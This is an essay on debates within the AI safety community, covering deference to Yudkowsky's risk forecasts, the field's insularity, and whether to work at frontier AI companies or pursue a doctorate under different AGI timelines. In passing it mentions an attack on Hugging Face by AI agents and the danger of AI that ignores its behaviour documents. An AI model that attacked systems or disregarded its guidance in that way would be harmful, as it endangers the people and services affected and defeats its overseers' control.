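On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post, usually called "Death with Dignity", that was only partly an April Fools' joke. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and that his institute should therefore help it to die with a little more dignity, by which he meant raising its tiny chance of survival. The post frightened many readers. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, thought their reaction showed how much people deferred to Yudkowsky, because the post contained few substantial arguments.

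Garfinkel responded that June with *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He wanted people to read Yudkowsky's arguments, but to give his estimate of the risk no more weight than the estimate of any other smart person who has thought about it for a long time. He worried most about newcomers, who tend to trust famous figures and may not know how many others disagree. If they overestimate the danger, they may neglect other risks, become anxious and isolated, and make the community look like a cult. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, which he called extremely high. He noted that Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him and has often warned them not to.

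Most of the post is a list of forecasts and arguments in which, according to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky was too confident.

| Date | Yudkowsky's position | Garfinkel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Advanced nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and cause extinction by default | It didn't arrive |
| 2001 | His small team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It didn't |
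| 2008 | A small team with a key insight and little computing power could build an AI that suddenly transforms the world | Progress has needed huge amounts of computing power and data |
| Early 2010s | The chance of doom was about 50 per cent | The arguments had large gaps and relied on a very sudden leap in ability |
| 2016 | Theorems about rational choice tell us how advanced AI will behave | They tell us little or nothing about real systems |

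Garfinkel considers the first two clear failures and the others open to dispute. The 2008 entry comes from a long debate with Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky imagined programmers building "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky expected growth of twenty orders of magnitude in a week. He answered that it would take some years to reach a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement to reach nanotechnology, and more after that. Hanson made mistakes too, such as praising Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by writing it down as rules, which now looks like a dead end.

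Garfinkel also complained that Yudkowsky had never, as far as he knew, publicly taken these failures into account. But Garfinkel called his own examples "cherry-picked" and said a fuller review would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky already had many admirers and often drew attention to his own successes. He also thought there was about a 50 per cent chance he would need to correct something. The list shows that Yudkowsky has been confidently wrong, but not how often, because we don't know how many good predictions Garfinkel left out.

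### Should accuracy decide whom to follow?

In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo agreed that many people gave Yudkowsky too much weight, but strongly disliked Garfinkel's method. He argued that anyone who opens up a new subject has to make large claims, some of which will be wrong, and that cautious people have fewer embarrassing predictions partly because they proposed fewer ideas. Ngo thinks the main reason to defer to someone is to learn which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky deserves more weight on that question than almost anyone. He thinks people can correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence separately.

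Garfinkel replied that having original ideas and giving reliable probabilities are different abilities. By 2022 most people in the community already accepted that AI risk deserved attention, and needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was nearer 5 per cent or 99. He later added that the first person to take the Covid-19 lab-leak theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it's true. Pioneers may be attached to their theory, or may have adopted it early because they believe things too easily.

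Rohin Shah gave an example of a decision that depends heavily on the probability of AI doom. Preventing a pandemic from causing extinction does no lasting good if AI kills everyone anyway, so a 50 per cent chance of doom halves the value of this work. A 99.99 per cent chance, roughly the figure Shah attributed to Yudkowsky, leaves only one ten-thousandth of its value, and a donor who takes that figure literally should stop funding the work.

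Ngo didn't think anyone should take the figure literally. He would divide resources among broad worldviews and spend each share on whatever makes sense under that view. Suppose a donor allots half of a $1 million budget to Yudkowsky's view. The best use of that money under his view may be the same whether he puts doom at 90 per cent or 99.99. Shah accepted this as a reasonable way to defer, but someone still has to choose the share. If Garfinkel's evidence persuades the donor to cut it from 50 to 30 per cent, $200,000 goes elsewhere. So track records still matter under Ngo's method, though the exact probabilities matter much less.

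Ngo also worried about rewarding people for good calibration. People who report the consensus will look more reliable than people who report their own impressions, so others will defer to the first group. Eventually people will defer to people who are themselves deferring, and the original thinkers will lose influence.

His other evidence is less convincing. Ngo pointed out that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. That supports Yudkowsky if they moved because they had checked the arguments, but it adds almost no evidence if they were trusting him or one another.

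Oliver Habryka objected more angrily, comparing quoting the 1999 forecast to criticising someone for a high-school essay. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's website disowns everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. Yudkowsky had also called the 2001 forecast "only a guess". Habryka still believed most of the disputed arguments, and was confident he could write a more damaging list about any other leading figure in effective altruism. Another commenter replied that disowning a failed prediction doesn't remove it from the record. Habryka answered that a person who has visibly learned from a mistake is less likely to repeat it.

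Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't properly defended his claim about how much weight Yudkowsky deserves, and that he should have explained how he chose his examples. He thought he might drop the one about theorems, but he still considered the nanotechnology forecast relevant, because very few people of that age decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within about ten years and then found an organisation to deal with it. The belief also closely resembles Yudkowsky's view of AI.

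### What later events have shown

Garfinkel's criticism of the 2008 forecast has held up well on computing power. According to Transformer, training a leading model by 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars of computing, far more than a computer in a basement could provide. Several companies compete closely, and AI was an election issue before anyone had built a superintelligence.

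The question of speed is still open. Garfinkel thought in 2022 that Yudkowsky's forecast of a sudden leap would very likely prove wrong. If AGI arrives with only a few months' warning, as 80,000 Hours thinks it could, that forecast will have been closer to right, even though Yudkowsky was wrong to expect AGI to be built in a basement.

Ngo's claim about which ideas to take seriously also looks stronger now. Someone who had followed the general direction of Yudkowsky's views would have been less surprised by the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face and the solution of a Millennium Prize problem than someone who had followed the superforecasters. But Christiano and Cotra had also warned about very powerful AI, and they expected it to need enormous computing power. A newcomer in 2022 could have taken the danger seriously by following them instead, which supports Garfinkel's advice not to single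 out Yudkowsky. The attack doesn't support the argument from theorems, since companies had deliberately trained those systems to pursue goals.

Nothing has tested the estimates of the probability of extinction. Yudkowsky and Garfinkel were both talking about systems more powerful than any that exist, so humanity's survival to December 2026 is almost no evidence as to which of them is right.

The field hasn't simply adopted Yudkowsky's number. The safety leaders' median of 25 per cent is far below his estimate and far above Garfinkel's. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* spoke to 17 experts, met more opposition to standard views than expected, and concluded that the field is more divided than outsiders may realise. But people who give very different probabilities can still share an assumption that few of them have checked.

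### How closed the field is

Eric Drexler, whose work on nanotechnology Yudkowsky drew on in 1999, thinks AI safety has such an assumption. He complains of an "unconditional anthropomorphism that approaches dogma", the belief that any sufficiently capable AI must resemble an animal. Animals act from a single point of view and struggle to survive because evolution favoured those that did. AI systems have no such history, so Drexler thinks they could resemble animals but people are wrong to treat this as inevitable. Companies are choosing to build agents anyway, so the danger may be real even if the assumption is false. But the assumption can lead people to overlook the option of building something else.

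Celia Ford's December 2025 report for Transformer on the field's insularity described working habits that could help an assumption like this survive. Many safety researchers publish on LessWrong or as preprints, without waiting for outside expert review. They have good reasons. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, which Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research compares to three years in any other field, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. But the researchers also lose one of the main ways strangers might notice their mistakes. When the AI professor David Krueger asked non-academics in the field why they didn't publish in the usual places, one reason they gave was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

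Hiring can have the same effect. Alex Altair, who had been choosing researchers for a new team, told Ford that it was much easier to hire someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. A field that always hires this way will keep choosing people who have heard the same arguments.

Ford also reports complaints that a few institutions decide what becomes fashionable. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. Some language researchers say that newcomers to the subject keep rediscovering existing methods because they don't engage with academic work. But fashions can change. In the week Ford's report came out, Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of this research.

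More established sources don't remove the bias. A former OpenAI researcher told Ford that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. University computer science may not be neutral either. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that a few powerful industrialists limit what researchers in the discipline can publish.

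Burrell and Metcalf were introducing a journal issue on AI and power, which included *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues. Ahmed and her colleagues examine web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that the AI safety community recruits people and produces knowledge through the same activities. In their example, a computer science student joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career to reduce AI risk and takes a job building language models. The student then realises that this community increasingly shapes how companies, journalists and governments think about AI.

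True beliefs can spread this way too. Medical schools select students, teach them, and later rely on some of them to write the textbooks. But doctors can often see whether their patients recover, while nobody has yet seen what a superintelligence does, so a mistake about it could last much longer. In a later talk at UC Santa Cruz in 2025, Ahmed asked how AGI went from a niche thought experiment to something policymakers treat as inevitable. The community's recruitment is probably part of the answer, but so is the enormous improvement in AI, which many people noticed without reading the community's forums.

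In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences to measure how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as biased decisions. About 83 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same field, and 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two fields.

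The gap is probably real, but the method exaggerates it. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by their papers. A joint safety paper makes both co-authors count more as safety authors, so someone with only ethics papers could never have a co-author with only safety papers. The study also leaves out LessWrong and preprints, and many of its safety papers have little to do with extinction.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, think that equating AI safety with existential risk makes the field unnecessarily narrow. It may exclude people who want safe AI for other reasons, give the public a false picture of the work, and lead people who doubt the extinction forecasts to resist safety measures in general. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that the most common concern was how systems cope with noisy or unusual data, partly because their search included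 the word "robust". They also stopped searching in November 2023 and, as they acknowledge, omitted forums such as LessWrong.

Their review still shows that many engineers work on making AI reliable without belonging to the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe. These engineers' opinions would be valuable because they are less likely to make the same mistakes as the safety researchers. But an expert on noisy data may never have considered whether people could control a superintelligence, and would need to study the arguments before giving an opinion.

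The field's funding, at least, now comes from more sources. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) lists 323 events in the field's history since 2005. Open Philanthropy provided most of the recorded money in the 2010s, but government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, and 24 new organisations appeared in 2024. The list covers recent years in more detail, so the growth is probably somewhat smaller than it appears. A group with several possible funders can more easily say something that one of them dislikes. But the new organisations may not add independent opinions if their founders learned the subject on the same courses.

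### Which arguments people hear

Even people who judge every argument on its merits depend on others to find the arguments. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) argues that this makes the case for extreme risk look stronger than it is. A small, intelligent community has spent years developing arguments for worrying about AGI, while no community has put the same effort into arguments against. People who find the idea absurd usually go and do something else, so most of the writing comes from those who find it plausible.

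The effect can be large even if everyone is honest. If there are ten equally good arguments on each side, and each doubles the odds in its side's favour, the full set leaves the odds even. But suppose full-time researchers find nine of the arguments for worrying, while busy sceptics find three of those against. A fair-minded reader then sees six more arguments for worrying than against, and concludes that the odds are 64 to 1 in favour of worrying.

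One of Sempere's fellow forecasters compared this to Christian theology. More people work full time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so believers will often seem to have the better arguments, whether or not God exists. The forecaster accepted that this imbalance doesn't show a view is false, since evolutionary biologists also have well-prepared answers to creationists.

One-on-one conversations with newcomers can add to the problem. Sempere has heard enthusiasts say that each newcomer has a different objection, and that they can convince people by talking to them one at a time. Suppose there are five objections, any of which would defeat the argument if sound, and the enthusiast's reply to each is 80 per cent likely to be correct. A newcomer who raises one objection and hears the reply may reasonably feel 80 per cent satisfied. But if the replies succeed or fail independently,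 the chance that all five are correct is only 33 per cent, so five newcomers who each raise a different objection could all leave more convinced than someone who had heard the whole discussion.

Sempere also distrusts the social pressure. People who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often raise their estimates of the risk. Sempere, who took part in a rationality camp run by people from the community, thinks that separating people from their normal lives makes them more receptive to strange ideas, true or false. He admits he is partly arguing against views he met between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still holds. He put the chance of doom by 2070 at around 10 per cent, so he is criticising people who are nearly certain of it, such as someone he had recently met who gave 96 per cent but had done badly on a test of how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

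One commenter replied that people have argued about AI risk for long enough to find most of the important points on both sides. They said that searching harder for arguments on one side matters much less by the thousandth argument than by the tenth. The commenter also thought that social pressure outside the community is stronger and pushes the other way, because AI killing everyone sounds like science fiction.

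The second reply has become somewhat weaker since 2023, because the heads of AI companies now discuss the danger in public. The first is somewhat stronger, because AI companies have far more money than safety groups and good reason to look for reassuring arguments. But much of what the industry pays for is campaigning, such as election adverts, which can't replace years of careful criticism.

A newcomer can partly correct for the imbalance by finding a neuroscientist or an engineer who looked into AI risk and wasn't persuaded. It is best to collect objections from several such people before hearing any replies, and then consider the objections together. They may well sound weaker than the replies, because a safety researcher has probably spent ten years on questions that the person objecting spent an afternoon on.

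## Whether to work for the companies building advanced AI

On careers, advisers disagree most about whether someone who fears advanced AI should help a company build it. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) counts some of these jobs among the most useful anywhere and warns that others may be extremely harmful. Its recommendation is "it's complicated". In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, a writer whom several software engineers had asked for advice said the answer was always no. Later that year Joe Carlsmith, who had spent almost seven years studying AI risk at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic, although he believed that technology like Anthropic's had at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future.

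Whether to work for these companies depends a lot on the job. People in safety roles try to lower the risk directly, for example by researching alignment, testing models for dangerous abilities or protecting them from theft. People in capabilities roles make the models more powerful. Most other staff, such as those in sales or recruitment, do neither, but 80,000 Hours thinks they mainly help the company succeed, which also brings more powerful AI closer. It advises readers to avoid non-safety roles unless they trust a company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping them.

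### The case for joining

Whoever builds superintelligence will need people who know how to make it safe. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that outside research is wasted if nobody inside the companies applies it. The writer replied that if outsiders produced a flawless alignment manual, ordinary engineers could probably follow it. But nobody has such a manual, and adapting unfinished methods to a new model surely takes people who understand both.

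According to 80,000 Hours, employees also have stronger models than outsiders can use, more computing power and more experienced collaborators. Companies can use employees' work immediately, because someone who drafts the rules for releasing a model can talk to the people who will have to follow them. Even the LessWrong writer credits Anthropic and DeepMind with landmark safety research, but considers it too little, too late.

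A company can influence its rivals too. In the summer of 2023 Anthropic adopted a "responsible scaling policy", which requires stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar frameworks within about a year. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced them. It probably did, although the British government was also asking companies for such policies that autumn.

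A newcomer shouldn't expect to have much influence. 80,000 Hours says that hoping to change a company's culture shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there. The LessWrong writer argues more bluntly that the most reckless company sets the pace for the rest. Employees may have more influence together, but those who signed the open letter of July 2026 addressed it to the American government rather than their employers.

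Some people would join mainly so that the companies aren't staffed only by people who are unworried about the danger. The philosopher Derek Shiller suspects that capabilities researchers would take the danger more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who was worried. Worried employees could also expose reckless behaviour, or at least leave a record of their objections. The LessWrong writer doubts that newcomers would see the most important secrets. Whistleblowers may also wait too long, because they usually get only one chance before the company keeps them away from sensitive work. Evidence that seems obvious to a researcher may not convince a politician. These are good reasons not to join just to raise the alarm, but they matter less to someone whose daily work is useful anyway.

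### The case against

Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that even the safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do more harm than good on average. Remmelt thinks they can't catch up with colleagues who keep making the systems larger and connecting them to more things. Their methods for inspecting and steering models help the company sell them, and their findings about dangerous abilities can give other researchers ideas. Remmelt adds that competition pushes companies towards products, and that managers can move staff to work they didn't agree to do when they joined. A visible safety team also helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers.

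Some of these arguments also apply outside the companies. If nobody can catch up with the growing complexity of AI, safety research is futile at a university too. Companies can also read and use what outsiders publish. The arguments about management and reputation are more specific to company jobs. Remmelt had heard secondhand that Google was making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their time on its Gemini model, but couldn't confirm it. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other jobs to people who applied for safety roles.

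The best example of safety work that helped sales is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Researchers widely regard it as an alignment technique, but it also made chatbots much more useful and arguably sped up the whole field of AI. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still lowers the risk overall, but acknowledges that experts disagree about which research has that effect.

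Shiller asked Remmelt whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. Remmelt would welcome employees who restricted what the systems are used for, as engineers do with other dangerous machines. But if the safety staff are close to ceremonial, Remmelt would rather the companies hired none and admitted that they are racing ahead recklessly. Shiller replied that it was far from obvious that these jobs are ceremonial. Remmelt saw some hope that safety researchers could do more good than harm there if some employees exposed bad engineering practices.

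A job at an AI company can also change the employee's judgement. 80,000 Hours warns that people who think a company underestimates the danger may come to underestimate it themselves, simply because their colleagues do. They might also change their minds for good reasons, and it is hard for them to tell which has happened. Pay makes leaving harder. A commenter on Carlsmith's post estimated that Anthropic offers mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year, and a large part of it comes as shares that staff receive only if they stay long enough.

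Another commenter thought someone who helps to evaluate an AI shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if the evaluation goes badly. Carlsmith (2025) had acknowledged this conflict in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, and he replied that he would accept the shares for now, partly to donate the money and partly for his own security, his family and his freedom to choose later jobs. An Anthropic employee who also holds shares reported never thinking about them when arguing for measures that would cost the company money. This employee felt much more pressure from colleagues, from having a secure, high-status job and from not wanting to hurt people's feelings. A third commenter pointed out that people often don't notice what influences them.

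If the employee is right about the colleagues, giving up the shares would remove only a small part of the bias. Promising them to charity would remove none of it, because an employee who cares about the charity still wants the share price to rise.

Former employees haven't always been free to warn newcomers. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that stopped them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Outsiders could therefore infer very little from the silence of people who left before then.

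Joining a company also signals support for it to people who know nothing about the job. Carlsmith worried that his move would make Anthropic look more trustworthy than he thinks it is, and wrote his post partly to explain the limits of his endorsement. But many more people will hear that someone known for worrying about AI risk joined Anthropic than will read his several thousand words of reservations.

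### How much good the job must do

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought the case against these jobs fails for anyone who gives the companies even a 20 per cent chance of building an aligned superintelligence, because one person who raised that chance to 20.01 per cent would have done something incredible. Another commenter replied that the employee might also speed up AI and leave everyone else less time. This commenter assumed that non-profit researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of solving alignment if they had enough time, and calculated that an employee who reduced that chance by more than 0.0025 percentage points would do net harm.

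The commenter didn't explain the figure, but it is correct if the two efforts succeed or fail independently and one success is enough. If the company's chance is a and the non-profits' chance is b, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

*1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)*

If the company has a 20 per cent chance of success (a) and the non-profits have an 80 per cent chance (b), the chance that at least one succeeds is 84 per cent. Raising the company's chance by 0.01 points matters only in the 20 per cent of cases where the non-profits fail, so it raises the overall chance by 0.002 points. Lowering the non-profits' chance by 0.0025 points matters only in the 80 per cent of cases where the company fails, so it lowers the overall chance by the same amount.

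The company's chance hardly affects the result, though the commenters argued about whether 20 per cent was too high. If it were only 1 per cent, the break-even loss would be 0.0020 points instead of 0.0025. The non-profits' chance matters much more. If it were 5 per cent, perhaps because no company would wait for them to finish, they could lose nearly 0.012 points before the employee did net harm.

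To compare safety and capabilities roles, we also need to know how much each speeds up AI and how much harm that does:

*break-even cut in risk = years by which the job brings superintelligence forward × risk added by each lost year*

Suppose that 3,000 equally able people determine the pace of AI research, and that progress is proportional to their number. One more capabilities researcher who stays for three years brings superintelligence forward by a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours. If each year of lost time adds 2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, nine hours adds 0.002 points. A safety researcher who speeds up AI by a tenth as much adds 0.0002 points, which is still 16,000 deaths on average, and has to reduce the risk by at least that amount to break even.

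| Assumptions | Break-even cut in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Safety role, as above | 0.0002 |
| Safety role, but each lost year adds 10 points of risk | 0.001 |
| Safety role that speeds up AI as much as a capabilities role | 0.002 |
| Safety role with both of these changes | 0.01 |
| Safety role, but a lost year adds no risk | 0 |
| Capabilities role, as above | 0.002 |

The employee in the LessWrong example reduces the risk by 0.002 points, ten times the figure in the first row but a fifth of the figure in the fourth. So people can agree about how useful the safety work is and still disagree about whether to take the job.

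How much harm losing a year would do is especially uncertain. The LessWrong writer thinks no company is on track to solve the hard problems, which makes every year valuable. 80,000 Hours mentions that slower progress now might let computing power build up, so that AI would later improve very suddenly. In that case, losing a year now might do little harm.

Averages can also hide rare but important discoveries. If one safety researcher in 1,000 invents something that brings superintelligence forward by a month, that adds about 0.17 points of risk. Averaged over all 1,000 researchers, that is 0.00017 points each, which nearly doubles the figure in the first row.

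Applicants often say that somebody else would do the job anyway. If the next candidate would do the same work almost as well, the applicant's good and bad effects shrink in the same proportion, so the argument can't turn a harmful job into a good one. The argument matters more if the next candidate would do the job differently, for example by neglecting safety. 80,000 Hours adds that an offer is some evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the runner-up, and so would do more harm if the work is harmful.

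Another LessWrong commenter argued that alignment researchers needn't worry about speeding up AI, because the world spends over $600 billion a year on AI and less than $0.2 billion on making it safe. On these figures, an extra $1 million for safety work raises safety spending by 0.5 per cent and total AI spending by less than 0.0002 per cent. This is a good reason to expect most safety researchers to speed up AI very little, but it doesn't show that their work reduces the risk.

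The first two commenters disagreed mostly about that. One expected successful alignment research to look much like normal machine learning, which the companies do well. The other thought the companies' leaders were only pretending to try, and would interfere with any research whose conclusions threatened profits. Someone who agrees with the second commenter should expect almost no benefit from a safety role, even if the role barely speeds up AI. A capabilities role is worthwhile only if the company's success reduces the risk, perhaps because the company is more careful than its rivals.

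### The dispute over job listings

80,000 Hours lists vacancies at AI companies on its job board, so it has to judge whether strangers should work there. In 2023 Remmelt complained privately that the board's AI safety section included IT support at OpenAI and product management at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours removed one of the listings Remmelt had flagged and left most of the others. In February 2024 Benjamin Hilton, then at 80,000 Hours, replied publicly that working at these companies "even in non-safety roles" could be the best career step for some readers. Hilton had earlier rejected a comparison of AI companies to oil companies and the Manhattan Project, arguing that a careful AI company might greatly reduce existential risk.

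OpenAI soon made it harder to believe that it was such a company. It had promised 20 per cent of its computing power to a "superalignment" team, which reportedly never received it. In spring 2024 several senior members left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The agreements that had kept former staff quiet also became public.

Raemon argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (3 July 2024) that the community should stop giving OpenAI free publicity and recruits. Raemon accepted that some people might do good there, but thought they would need skills and background knowledge that a job board can't select for.

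Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied within two hours. Barnes had also lost confidence that OpenAI would put existential safety first, and for about a month had listed only its jobs in security and direct safety work. Even a reckless company wants to prevent the theft of its models, and Barnes thought the whole world benefits when it succeeds.

Raemon disagreed only weakly about the security jobs, but asked how Barnes would recognise a job that was labelled as safety but wasn't safety work. Raemon thought there was a 60 per cent chance that one listed alignment job was really capabilities work. Barnes relied on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams, and would reconsider a team that published no relevant safety research within about a year. Raemon answered that OpenAI had broken its promise to one safety team, so its descriptions of the others didn't deserve so much trust. Publications are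 a better test than descriptions, but people may take the jobs before the year is up.

Others thought the main problem was the job board's apparent endorsement. A commenter, Elizabeth, argued that anyone who needs 80,000 Hours to tell them OpenAI is hiring probably won't contribute much to safety there, and that the listing would mostly influence people who were hesitating. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested a separate section for organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse. Oliver Habryka drafted a warning that compared taking the safety jobs to joining a tobacco company in the hope of making it less harmful. Two days after the post, Barnes changed the notes on the listings. Raemon called the change an improvement but still insufficient.

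80,000 Hours also became more cautious in its general advice. In a forum notice of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, Koehler (2024) said that events since the article's first version had made the organisation more concerned about these jobs. Barnes has since said that its job board doesn't post capabilities roles at frontier companies, and that 80,000 Hours won't list a job it considers harmful even if a reader might do less damage in it than someone else would. This policy is stricter than Hilton's position in early 2024.

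80,000 Hours's current policy is that a listing on its job board endorses the role, not the organisation. It also says that its reviewers normally spend less than a minute on each role when they know the organisation and the type of job. That may be enough to rule out a sales job, but not to find out whether an alignment team gets the computing power it needs. Applicants still have to ask the team about that, and preferably also people who have left it.

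These listings may now reach more experienced people. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced in July that the board would stop posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. In August, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* also listed an AI company job, a role at OpenAI researching the safety of AI that improves itself, labelled "Direct high impact on an important cause".

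### People who joined, stayed or left

Carlsmith took something close to a safety role, helping to write the document that describes how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. He accepts that most of the danger may come from AI that ignores such documents. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm on average, though he is less sure than he would like. He also thinks neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

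Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed that the company would have to approve anything he published about his work there. He could otherwise write freely about AI, as long as he made clear that he wasn't speaking for the company. If he can't write as much as he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. One reader replied that many Anthropic employees seem to share his views, but the company's lobbying doesn't appear to reflect them. If so, hiring people worried about AI risk has changed Anthropic's politics less than supporters of these jobs might hope.

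Another Anthropic employee defended a capabilities role in 2025. The employee thought the work reduced existential risk overall, but put the chance that it was "a horrible mistake" and immensely harmful at around 25 per cent. At those odds, the job is worth doing only if the harm in the bad case would be less than three times the good in the other case. The defence applies only to Anthropic, because the employee thought capabilities work at other AI companies was probably quite bad for the world.

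A critic answered that tobacco kills about eight million people a year, while superintelligence could kill eight billion. The employee replied that most people at AI companies don't believe they are doing anything so harmful, and that failing to consider the arguments properly is an ordinary human fault. Someone else objected that people who seek out so much power have a special duty to use it well. This dispute is about how much to blame people, and a newcomer can conclude that the job is a bad idea without settling it.

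People who resign can give outsiders information that current staff may find hard to give. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo publicly criticised the company's approach to safety after leaving in 2024. Jacob Coxon gave his warning in September 2026 after leaving Anthropic. But their departures left fewer worried people inside the companies. Newcomers who speak only to people who resigned will also get as skewed a picture as those who speak only to current staff. 80,000 Hours expects current staff to be mostly honest but more inclined than average to believe in their company's decisions.

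80,000 Hours, like Karnofsky, wants people to stay ready to quit, and it tells those who join a company to keep friends outside it. People may find it easiest to decide before they start what would justify quitting, because the salary and new colleagues won't yet have influenced their answer. For example, a safety researcher could write down that they will leave if a manager moves them to product work or if their team doesn't get the computing power it was promised.

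## How the expected arrival of advanced AI changes the advice

A safety researcher who joins an AI company can start work on its newest models within weeks. Many other routes into the field begin with years of study, which are worthwhile only if there is still useful work to do afterwards. Choosing a plan is therefore hard without some idea of when advanced AI will arrive, and forecasts of its arrival, usually called timelines, differ by more than twenty years.

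### A doctorate or a job

Suppose the physics teacher could take a job in AI safety now and do one unit of useful work a year. The teacher could instead spend five years on a doctorate, doing no useful work in that time, and then do three units a year. Either way, the teacher will retire in 30 years, and no work done after AGI arrives will count.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who leads a small research nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, guessed in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) that companies had about a 50 per cent chance of automating AI research by the end of 2028. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AGI in 2050. If the teacher treats both as forecasts of AGI and assumes that its chance of arriving is the same every year, the early forecast implies a chance of about 29 per cent a year and the late one about 3 per cent.

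| | Early forecast (median 2028) | Late forecast (median 2050) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI arrives before the doctorate ends | 82% | 13% |
| Expected units of work if the teacher takes the job | 2.9 | 20 |
| Expected units of work if the teacher does the doctorate | 1.5 | 46 |

The job is nearly twice as good as the doctorate under the early forecast, but less than half as good under the late one. But doctoral research can be useful too, and if it is worth half a unit a year, the doctorate yields 2.7 units under the early forecast, almost as many as the job.

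A teacher who finds the two forecasts equally likely might average the columns, which favours the doctorate by 24 units to 11. The late forecast dominates that average because it leaves many more years to work in. But a year's work probably matters more if AGI is close, because the field will have done less by the time it arrives. For the job to be the better choice, a year's work would have to matter about 19 times as much under the early forecast as under the late one. That ratio isn't absurd, since the expected wait is twelve times as long under the late forecast, and the field would probably grow during it.

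The arrival of AGI may also be the wrong deadline to plan around. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes several deadlines, including the date when AI takes over AI research and the date after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. An alignment researcher may have little to add once AI does the research better, but a campaigner could still be useful until the second date. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't especially worried expect AGI very soon but think it will take a long time to transform the real world. On that view, there may be time for a doctorate even if AGI arrives in 2028.

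### Todd's three scenarios

In *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice*, Qureshi (2026) discusses three scenarios with Todd: one in which AGI arrives by 2029, one in which AI progress levels off for decades, and one in between.

Todd takes the earliest one seriously partly because several people with strong forecasting records told him in the San Francisco Bay Area in February that there was about a 10 per cent chance that AI would begin automating AI research in 2026. Jack Clark of Anthropic has put the chance of automation by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. Todd thinks each company could then run the equivalent of about ten million researchers, and might make five years' progress in one year.

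Even so, Todd doesn't think everyone has to bet on the earliest scenario, because a new graduate and a senior government official have very different amounts of influence today. In the teacher's example, the doctorate beats the job under the early forecast only if it multiplies the teacher's yearly contribution by more than 5.7. Under the late forecast, the threshold is only 1.3. A graduate who can do almost nothing useful yet might manage a sixfold increase. An official who already advises ministers would gain little from more study, and may have retired long before AGI arrives in the latest scenario.

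So the official should plan for an early arrival, while the graduate can reasonably plan for a later one. This also suits the field, which needs some people ready in 2028 and others ready in 2038. The graduate should still check that the training would make such a large difference, since Todd himself thinks newcomers can move into many of these jobs within a couple of months.

### A three-year plan whose end date moved

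Nikola Jurkovic's posts show how advice changes when it closely follows a forecast. In December 2024 Jurkovic published *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, which drew on workshops with around 50 participants. Jurkovic defined AGI as a system that could do 95 per cent of the remote work that existed in 2022, and gave the end of 2027 as the median date for its arrival.

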